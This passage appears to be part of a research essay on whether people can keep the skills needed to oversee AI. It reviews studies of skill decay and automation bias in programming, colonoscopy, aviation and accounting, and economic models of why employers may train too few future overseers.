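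The new jobs also tend to require experience in the old ones. Before Meta lets an AI system make real moderation decisions, it compares the system's choices with those of its most experienced reviewers. Those reviewers gained that experience by judging many ordinary posts, and Meta is now giving that work to AI.

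## Do people need to do the work in order to check it?

People probably don't need to do a job for years before they can check the work, but they do seem to need practice solving its problems themselves. The best evidence for this is a one-hour experiment with programmers, and its results may not hold over a career. There is also some evidence that experienced people get worse at working unaided once they rely on a machine, but the best-known study has serious weaknesses and a later one found no lasting loss.

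The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes "deskilling", when experts stop practising and get worse, from "never-skilling", when novices never become good. Researchers often call the first skill decay. Experts may recover a decayed skill with practice, but novices who never learned it would have to start from the beginning.

### Bainbridge's control rooms

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators who watched an automated plant and took over when something went wrong. Experienced operators could move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot and corrected. Bainbridge argued that this fine control fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may have a beginner's skill when they take over. At that point the plant is behaving strangely and needs a better-than-average operator.

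Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of the process, and watching does little to maintain that knowledge either. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build up knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching without practical exercises was a poor substitute, because trainees would not understand much of it and would soon forget the rest.

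Bainbridge's point that people are poor at monitoring came from studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but a person can copy down a reading without thinking.

Bainbridge based these arguments on earlier research and industry examples rather than an experiment of her own. Later researchers have tested parts of her arguments, mostly in programming, medicine and aviation.

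### What programmers learned with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, such as writing a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of the program run. All could read the instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks.

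Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The questions covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. They left out questions about writing code because they wanted to limit the effect of syntax errors, which a programmer can easily fix with AI or a web search.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. A summary of the study by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. A gap of 4.15 points is closer to 15 percentage points than to 17, but it is large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

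The widest gap was in the questions about finding errors. A typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a programmer with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people who fixed them had to learn the ideas that the quiz later tested. It is plausible that fixing more errors explains the gap, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types and did not vary the number of errors experimentally.

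They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
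| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 percent. People who copied out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. Learning seems to depend on having to think the problem through rather than on producing the code.

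The groups are tiny, however, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so telling everyone to work that way might not raise others' scores to the same level.

The experiment also covers only a small part of learning a job. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so most were experienced programmers learning a new tool. They took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the results don't show how much either group would remember a month later. They were told to work as fast as possible, and they had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin did not compare AI with help from a colleague, which might also reduce learning if the colleague simply supplies the answer.

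The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current AI agents can do the whole task with much less involvement from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to harm learning more, because some participants spent several minutes working out what to ask the chatbot and probably learned from that.

In the first of their early trials, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next trial after explicit warnings. An employer that wants beginners to practise without AI may have to do more than ask them to.

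### Evidence from workplaces and classrooms

Some workers do seem to learn from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, whose call-centre study found that an AI assistant helped novices most, also looked at what happened when the software occasionally failed. Agents who had been using it still worked faster during these failures than they had before they got it. The assistant's suggested replies may have served as examples, because agents still had to run the conversation and decide what to use. However, the failures were rare, and working faster doesn't show that the agents could notice a wrong answer.

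Shen and Tamkin cite a less encouraging experiment, in which AI helped consultants without a technical background do data science. The consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI.

Trials of AI tutors have also had mixed results. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor had raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress there. The strongest students gained most. In October, Liu and colleagues reported that access to an AI tutor at a US university had lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison of sections of the same course. The students, subjects and measures all differed, so these trials cannot show which feature of a tutor helps or harms. The Sierra Leone result does show that learning with AI is not always worse.

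There is little evidence from people learning a demanding skill over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of learners practise in a different style from earlier ones, and that the change did not come from established users taking up AI. The new style is consistent with AI-assisted practice, but the study does not show that AI caused it.

### Did doctors get worse at finding growths?

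During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

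Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the same decline happened elsewhere, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred.

The main comparison is between two periods, and choosing the AI days at random does not control for the many other changes between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the increased workload could have influenced the results. Budzyń and colleagues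 had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors were rushing.

The other measures show weaker evidence of decline. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Critics quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argue that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Detection also fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, so some of the decline there may have been unrelated to AI.

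On days with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI. This is also odd, because trials of this system had shown it raising detection by about a fifth. Something probably lowered detection in the second period, both with and without AI. The cause could have been a loss of skill or attention, but it could equally have been the workload or the mix of patients.

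### A later trial found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Such growths are easier to record than adenomas because they don't need a laboratory test.

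| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The less experienced ones found more with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not detect any benefit once the AI was gone, so these doctors apparently did not learn from using it. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of experience between the first and last stages, so ordinary improvement could have masked a small harmful effect of AI.

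The Norwegian and Polish studies are the best evidence for each side, and Yuichi Mori co-authored both. Their results do not necessarily conflict. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

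But the Norwegian trial is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a lasting fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last stage, and one did only 14.

A Japanese study followed 53 doctors for three years as they used AI in some examinations but not others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept getting better at unaided examinations, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. This counts against a large decline in unaided skill, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

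*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises a different worry, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors using AI found more small growths but fewer large adenomas, and less than half as many invasive cancers. The study did not assign patients to AI at random, so unmeasured differences between the patients could also explain these results. If the letter is right, the harm comes from using AI and would stop when the doctor switched it off.

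In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, still found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence from medicine is therefore little more than an early warning.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. When the automation no longer did these tasks for them, they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failures, which are the skills closest to oversight work.

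Manual skill also seems to depend on practice. Gan and Gan describe a study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This fits Casner's result if pilots without recent practice keep enough control to fly safely but lose some precision, much as Bainbridge expected.

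Neither study tested the same pilots before and after they came to rely on automation. Casner's pilots may never have been good at the mental tasks they struggled with. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, pilots with little recent practice may have differed in other ways, for example because they flew long-haul routes with few landings. A broader research review, which Gan and Gan also cite, found that skills decay without use, mental ones faster than physical ones. Aviation and nuclear regulators consider the risk serious enough to require recent practice.

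In office work, the evidence is mostly descriptive. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to manage clients' fixed assets, including calculating how much value machines and buildings lost each year. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff discovered how much they had forgotten. Until then, neither they nor their managers had paid much attention to whether the staff still understood the calculations.

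The researchers studied one firm and reconstructed events largely from interviews. They had no tests of the accountants' earlier skill, so they could not measure how much they had lost. But the case shows how a loss of skill can go unnoticed. The software kept producing accounts that looked correct, and nobody had a reason to test whether the staff could work without it.

### Lost skill or too much trust?

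People can miss an AI system's mistake even when they have the skill to find it. One possible reason is automation bias, the habit of accepting a tool's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss problems that the tool does not flag, or to follow its advice when it is wrong. According to Gan and Gan's summary of a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, experts also have this bias, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

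In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias with 27 radiologists, who classified breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct answer about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent. Their skill could not have changed from one image to the next, so the difference was due to the suggestion. Experience gave some protection, so a shortage of experienced people could make automation bias worse.

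An employer can tell the two problems apart by planting known errors and testing people both with the tool off and with the tool on but giving a wrong answer.

| Condition of the checker | Tool off | Tool on but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and attentive | Finds the error | Finds the error |
| Skilled but too trusting | Finds the error | Misses the error |
| Skill has decayed | Misses the error | Misses the error |

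Testing people while they use the tool cannot show whether they miss its errors because they trust it too much or because they have lost the skill to catch them. These problems need different remedies. More practice at the work may do little for a skilled person who trusts the tool too much. Requiring people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer might help that person, but not someone who no longer knows what to look for.

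The Polish doctors missed growths with the tool off, so they cannot have been deferring to its output. They may have become less attentive without losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was helping them, and another in which people checking breast X-rays found less when they expected a computer to help. A habit of looking less carefully could carry over from days with AI to days without it, and it could fade within weeks once the AI was gone. That would explain both the Polish decline and the absence of a lasting decline in Norway, but nobody has shown that this happened.

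### Can people learn to check without doing the work?

Many people already check things they have never made. Laboratory staff learn to spot abnormal cells in cervical smears without training as doctors. Airport screeners train directly in checking, by learning to recognise weapons in X-ray images. Some of their machines give them regular practice and feedback by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and showing them which ones they missed.

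Checking can also be easier than doing. Solving a Sudoku may take half an hour, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute, because the rules define exactly what counts as a correct answer. Some oversight work is like this. A clerk can see that two account totals do not match without knowing how to prepare either account.

Other work has no such rule. Suppose an AI system investigates a security alert and concludes that there was no attack. To check this, an analyst has to know what traces an attack would have left and whether the AI looked for them, which is most of what the investigation itself requires. Bainbridge described a similar limit in control rooms. If a computer decides faster than people can, or weighs more factors, a person cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

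In Bainbridge's review of training methods, simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some faults, provided the fault was visible in a steady set of readings. To recognise faults that showed up as changes over time, people had to train on a simulator with changing readings. Neither kind of training prepared people for unfamiliar faults or taught them what to do about a fault once they had found it.

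Good simulations can still teach more than ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. In a simulation, trainees can practice ten times in a week on a failure they might see once in ten years on the job. But designers can include only the failures they have thought of, and ordinary work also produces unexpected ones.

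Whether overseers need to be able to do the work also depends on the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI system fails from finding errors in its output. Taking over requires the ability to do the work, but finding errors may not. They accept that overseers can be people specially trained to monitor AI as well as experts in the field. A company could therefore train some people directly to find errors, though it would still need a smaller number who can do the work.

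People have also feared losses of skill that mostly did not happen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with calculators still had to decide what to calculate, and an AI model can make that decision for them.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) includes a more recent example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon. Chehade once worried that young surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it depends on the new technology having become good enough for surgeons to handle its complications with it. AI may not correct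 its own errors that well, and overseers are there to check whether it does.

Even where people need to practise the work, they may not need decades of it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths more often than the experienced ones, both with and without AI, although they spent slightly longer looking and may have overestimated the size of some growths. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees began to find more adenomas after about 140 supervised examinations, and needed roughly 325 examinations in men or 539 in women to reach an adequate rate. In another study, trainees stopped getting better at detection after 300 examinations. If other kinds of checking are similar, an overseer needs hundreds of real cases with feedback, which is much more practice than a short course provides but would take only a small part of a career.

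To test the claim directly, researchers could give two groups of beginners the same hours of training. One group would handle ordinary cases from start to finish. The other would look for planted errors in finished cases, and an instructor would show them what they had missed. Several months later, both groups would look for errors without AI, including kinds new to both. If the second group found as many of the unfamiliar errors as the first, employers could automate beginners' work and still train people to check it. If the second group found only the familiar errors, the first group would have learned something from ordinary cases that the exercises didn't teach.

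## Why might employers train too few future overseers?

Beginners may learn to check AI by handling ordinary cases or by looking for planted errors, but either way they need paid hours and an experienced person's time. Employers may provide too little of both, because a worker who has learned a general skill can take it to a rival. Beginners used to cover the cost of their training by doing simple work, but AI now does much of that work more cheaply. This argument comes mostly from economic models, which differ on how far training would fall, and there is little data to test them.

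### Who pays for a skill the worker can take elsewhere?

A general skill is one that many employers can use, such as reviewing a contract or tracing a network fault. The standard analysis of who pays for such skills comes from *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962). If a bank spends $50,000 teaching a graduate to check financial models, and the training makes the graduate's work worth $30,000 a year more, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer a raise of almost $30,000. The first bank must match the offer or lose the worker, so it never recovers its $50,000. Becker concluded that in a competitive market workers, not firms, would pay for general training, by accepting lower wages while they learned.

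Beginners therefore give their employers mostly work, rather than money, in exchange for training. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. The fees cover the lawyer's salary and leave some money for the partners who do the training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) found that under the best contract for exchanging work for training, apprentices work inefficiently hard for little or no pay.

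The employer's training costs begin with recruitment. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) describes a law firm whose student recruitment programme cost nearly $500,000 a year in lawyers' time and expenses before any of the students had worked a billable hour.

AI weakens this bargain because clients will not pay $500 an hour for contract review that software can do in minutes. The employers Becker described worried about losing workers after training them, but employers now also get less from beginners during the training, which Silicon Continent calls the "AI-Becker problem". Automating junior work can remove the tasks beginners learn from as well as the revenue. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), the law professor Nik Guggenberger points out that junior work has always served both billing and training.

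The same problem applies to oversight work. A help desk that hired beginners to reset passwords got useful work from them in their first week. If AI resets the passwords, the desk has to pay beginners who cannot yet solve most of the cases that remain.

### When training still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, modelled an expert who teaches a beginner with no savings. The beginner can leave at any time, and the expert can't rely on a promise to pay later. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the beginner could leave the next day, so the expert teaches slowly and takes the beginner's work as payment.

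The expert has to give some knowledge away at the start, because a beginner who knows nothing has nothing to offer in return. In the most profitable arrangement, this free training raises the beginner's output to about 37 percent of a fully trained person's. The exact fraction is 1/*e*, where *e* is a mathematical constant of about 2.72.

It appears here because of interest. Let full output be 1, the interest rate *r*, and the length of the training *T* years. Beginners stay only if qualifying later is worth at least as much to them as leaving now, so their output at the start can be no more than *e*^(−*rT*) of full output. Their output then grows at the rate of interest, and in today's money the expert collects

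*T* × *e*^(−*rT*)

over the whole period. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, which makes the starting output exactly 1/*e*. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the training lasts ten years.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added an AI system that can do simple work by itself. Beginners now have to know enough to outperform it before their work is worth anything. AI may also make fully trained people more productive. The result depends on what the two economists call the expertise leverage ratio:

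ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who can just outperform AI

If the ratio is above *e*, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and it lasts just as long. If the ratio is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

The table shows some cases from this simple version of the model. In each case, a fully trained graduate produces $200,000 of work a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. The last column gives the present value of the work the employer receives, before subtracting wages, recruitment and teaching costs.

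| Ratio | Output needed to outperform AI | Output after the free training | Length of training | Value of the beginner's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $50,000 | $74,000 | 10 years | $736,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 6.9 years | $693,000 |
| 1.25 | $160,000 | $160,000 | 2.2 years | $357,000 |

With a ratio of 4, AI takes over only work the beginner would have outgrown during the free training, so nothing changes. With a ratio of 2, a beginner who produces $74,000 is no longer useful, so the employer has to teach more before it collects anything and then has less knowledge left to sell.

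The employer loses only about 6 percent when the ratio is 2, so trouble can begin at *e*, well before collapse. If AI also made graduates 10 percent more productive and the ratio stayed at 2, the employer would be better off than before. The employer's losses grow steeply only as the ratio approaches 1. An employer that spent $500,000 on recruiting and teaching each beginner could still afford to train at a ratio of 2, but not at 1.25. Garicano (2025) likewise warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that collapse is most likely where bringing in a new recruit is expensive.

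Shorter training is not necessarily bad. In the 2017 model, the expert prolongs training to get more work from the beginner, so a beginner who qualifies in seven years instead of ten learns just as much. The danger is that employers stop hiring beginners.

Nobody publishes these ratios, and they will change as AI improves. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, Kim (2026) reports that Rayo describes a race between what AI can do alone and what a trained person can do with its help. Oversight jobs could end up on either side of the threshold. An analyst who catches attacks that AI misses may be worth many times as much as one who barely improves on AI, but someone who checks routine invoices may not be.

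### Learning from weaker experts

Beginners could also keep their jobs but learn less. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, modelled a whole economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge from the expert they work for and later become exactly as good as that expert. Beginners compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay. They have no money to pay for a place, so once their pay under the best experts falls to zero, they cannot outbid each other.

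In a simple example, a city has 60 beginners, and each of its ten best experts needs six of them. AI then automates half of the beginners' tasks, so each top expert needs only three. The other 30 beginners find work with ten weaker experts, who previously could not hire anyone profitably. Employment stays the same, and output rises because more experts are active. But half of the next generation learns from weaker experts, and some of those beginners will later teach others.

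AI can also increase the hiring of beginners by saving the top experts supervision time. If they save enough to run twice as many projects, they will hire all 60 beginners again. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence shows only weaker employment among young workers, not where they went. Reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them are anecdotal.

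If Ide is right, the problem might not show up in employment figures at all. A security company might report a steady number of junior analysts even as fewer of them worked with someone who had investigated a serious attack. Researchers would need to track who trained whom, which payroll records do not show.

Employers may also ignore how their automation affects the supply of skilled people in their industry. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn from the tasks that AI has not taken, and skilled managers use AI to create new tasks. Each firm in the model is too small to affect the industry's supply of skilled people, so it leaves learning out of its decisions. If learning can be fast enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the first, beginners learn quickly and become managers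 who create plenty of new work for the next beginners. In the second, AI does most of the entry-level work, few people become skilled and little new work appears. Cheaper AI makes the first state better and the second worse.

### Experts who help to replace themselves

Catalini and colleagues think two processes put pressure on human oversight. The "Missing Junior Loop" cuts off the supply of future experts. In the "Codifier's Curse", companies pay current experts to correct AI outputs, write down their reasoning and label difficult cases, then use the results to train AI that can do more of their work.

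An expert may have good reason to go along with this, because the work pays and refusing would protect nobody's job if a colleague agreed. Meta's comparison of AI moderation decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers is a step in this direction, although it does not show that the reviewers will lose their jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect both forces to leave companies with a small, overstretched group of people who approve machines' work.

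The loop and the curse are theoretical predictions, and they partly offset each other. If experts can turn their judgment into training data, companies need fewer new experts. The combination is dangerous mainly when the data omit something, such as how to recognise a new kind of failure. The experts who might have recognised that failure may have retired by the time it happens.

### Keeping existing staff in practice

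Employers also have to decide how much work their existing workers should do without AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, modelled a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. In the model, giving workers part of the task lowers output now but maintains the skills they need to take over when the AI fails.

Rough arithmetic shows why a firm might limit workers' practice. Suppose that AI completes 90 of 100 daily tasks correctly and that a worker alone would complete 50. If the worker does a fifth of the tasks, the firm gets 82 correct instead of 90. After 100 days, the firm has given up 800 correct tasks, and the worker can complete 70 a day unaided instead of 50. The firm then gains 20 tasks on each day that the AI is down, so it needs 40 such days to make up the loss. If the AI is down one day a month, that takes more than three years, and the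 worker may have left by then.

In the model, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most room to improve. When workers can move and firms cannot easily compete on pay, for example because of fixed salary bands, firms also use practice to attract people who want to build their skills. This favours workers who are almost as good as the AI, because extra skill is worth most to them and letting them work reduces output only slightly. Competition for staff could therefore shift practice away from the beginners who need it most.

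Improvements in AI can increase or reduce how much practice workers get. Singh and colleagues separate capability, which is how well AI performs when it works, from reliability, which is how often it works. More reliable AI makes a human fallback less necessary. But workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so firms may give the most practice at a moderate level of reliability. More capable AI can encourage practice when workers are mobile, because in the model they learn more from a system further ahead of them.

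Workers' ability to change employers can also either increase or reduce the practice firms provide. If workers care little about how much skill a job builds, firms provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave, much as Becker's reasoning implies, but if workers care a great deal, firms may compete to provide it. Even two identical firms may act differently, with one building skill and the other hiring workers the first has trained.

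The worker in this model takes over whenever the AI fails. Overseers also have to catch mistakes that do not stop the system, and a firm that plans only for outages would undervalue that skill.

### Would scarcity attract new overseers?

If experienced overseers become scarce, their pay should rise and more people should want to join the profession. *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) found that this largely solves the problem if beginners' pay can fall as far as necessary, because beginners will accept lower pay for a chance at a better-paid senior job. In that case, fewer people train than before AI, but expertise does not die out.

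Rewards that come late are less attractive, however. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a choice between a career that requires experience and one that does not. In the model, automating junior tasks lowers pay at the start of the career that requires experience and raises it later. The table applies the model's pay formula to a profession in which senior staff receive 60 percent of the income before automation. It assumes that beginners value a dollar of senior pay a third less than a dollar paid now, because they have to wait for it, and that interest rates stay the same.

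| | Junior pay | Senior pay | Combined value to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Machines cost 10% less than juniors | $36,000 | $64,400 | $78,900 |
| Machines cost 75% less than juniors | $10,000 | $151,200 | $110,800 |

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a beginner makes the career less attractive, so some people choose another. If the machine is much cheaper, the career becomes more attractive, because the profession becomes so productive that senior pay rises sharply. Since AI often costs a small fraction of a beginner's salary, the last row may be closer to what will happen. But this helps only people who can live on $10,000 a year.

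Asriyan and colleagues tested their theory on American industries exposed to robots. They found that, among industries with the same overall exposure, employment after 1980 fell by about 10 percent more where the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated among younger workers. Workers in those industries also became older on average, and pay rose faster over a career. The theory predicts these results, but the industries may have differed in other ways, and most robots replace factory work rather than analysis.

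Zhang also examined what happens if beginners' pay cannot fall far enough. Minimum wage laws, rent and a lack of savings limit how low it can go, and AI can do routine office work for far less. The employer then has to pay for part of the training. It is reluctant to do so because rivals may poach the worker, and because managers judged on this year's results care little about who will be senior in ten years. Firms still train some people, but too few, and junior hiring falls most where graduates have the least money and credit.

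In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Garicano (2025) points out in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels, partly because questions of liability kept a person involved in every case. But taxpayers help fund the hospital residencies where American radiologists train, so their example does not show that private employers would have kept the training going.

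### Can employers recover the cost themselves?

Firms do pay for general training, although Becker's theory predicts that they never will. In *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, Acemoglu and Pischke explain that when workers cannot easily change jobs, training can raise the value of their work by more than it raises their pay. The bank in the earlier example spent $50,000 on a graduate whose work became worth $30,000 a year more. If rivals cannot tell how good the graduate is, they may offer a raise of only $20,000. The bank can match that and keep $10,000 a year, so it recovers its costs if the graduate stays for five years.

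Large companies can also spread the cost of instructors over many trainees and offer them promotions within the company. These advantages may be partly why IBM plans to hire more beginners while its AI answers routine questions.

American law firms illustrate how tempting it can be to recruit from rivals. Their hiring of lawyers from other firms rose 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from the research company SurePoint in Shuchman's *Big Law May Be Training AI Better Than Its Associates*. Lawyers who moved between firms outnumbered new entry-level lawyers for the third time in five years. Entry-level hiring at the largest firms had been flat for four years while revenue grew. Entry-level hiring has not collapsed, and the figures do not establish that AI caused these trends, but a profession cannot rely on recruiting from rivals for long unless some employers keep training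 new people.

AI could also make training cheaper. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice with AI to help people become experts faster. Drawing on his experience in security, Venables (2026) writes in *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development* that organisations are changing from pyramids into diamonds, with fewer beginners and a heavier mental load on mid-level staff. Among other remedies, he suggests building coaching into the AI tools that beginners use.

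Employers could also give beginners different work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests a call-centre career that starts with supervising and correcting AI. A worker might rise from voice agent to escalation specialist, then to evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and finally running operations. Beginners would learn mostly from AI output instead of customers' calls. It is still unclear whether firms will invest in such careers, or whether people learn as much from correcting AI as from doing the work.

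The cost of training an overseer might be modest if a few hundred cases with feedback are enough, as research on colonoscopy trainees suggests they could be. At an hour each, 300 cases would take about eight weeks of a beginner's time, plus the time of an instructor. An employer could recover that cost much sooner than the cost of a ten-year apprenticeship. Oversight work with rare and varied failures would probably take far longer to learn.

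### Ways to pay for training

If the main obstacle is that beginners cannot afford to work for very little, lending them money may be the cheapest remedy. *Beyond Becker* draws the same conclusion from Becker's theory, arguing that better loans may be a better answer than subsidies if workers train too little because they cannot borrow. Private lenders are wary because they cannot repossess a skill, so a government would probably have to provide or guarantee the loans. Beginners would also risk that AI will be able to do their new job before they have paid off the debt.

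Under a bonded contract, the employer in effect lends the worker the cost of training. The worker agrees either to stay for some years afterward at reduced pay or to repay part of the cost on leaving. This directly addresses poaching, and it may suit an expensive course with a clear price. But it can trap people in bad jobs, and an employer can use it to keep wages down after recovering its costs. From January 2026, California banned many contracts that charge workers for leaving, with an exception for approved apprenticeships.

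Subsidies move the cost of training to taxpayers. Singapore refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. But it is hard to ensure that the money buys skill. Zhang notes that a beginner hired for a subsidy may learn nothing, so someone has to verify the training. A government could instead pay when the trainee passes a test, such as finding planted errors with the AI turned off. That would reward skill, but the money would arrive years later, too late to matter much to a manager who cares about this year's results. Paying part at the start and part after a test would be a reasonable compromise.

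A levy makes employers share the cost of training. Large British employers pay a small payroll tax that they can reclaim only for approved training. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes a related fund, with contributions from firms that automate entry-level jobs. This would discourage free riding, because a company that only hired workers trained elsewhere would still pay. But companies often remove junior jobs by leaving them unfilled, so it would be hard to decide how much each company owes. A levy on all large employers is simpler. Britain's experience suggests that the spending rules matter a great deal. After the levy began in 2017, the number of new apprenticeships in England fell, and more of the money went to higher-level courses, often for people who already had jobs.

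A general tax on AI would be less targeted, and Afrouzi and colleagues warn that it could backfire by also discouraging managers from using AI to create new work. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. This works in their model, but a tax office would struggle to tell the two uses apart when one subscription covers both.

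In Asriyan and colleagues' model, people who are already senior gain from automation because they receive the higher senior pay without having first worked for the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the long-run loss of expertise would therefore leave some workers worse off.

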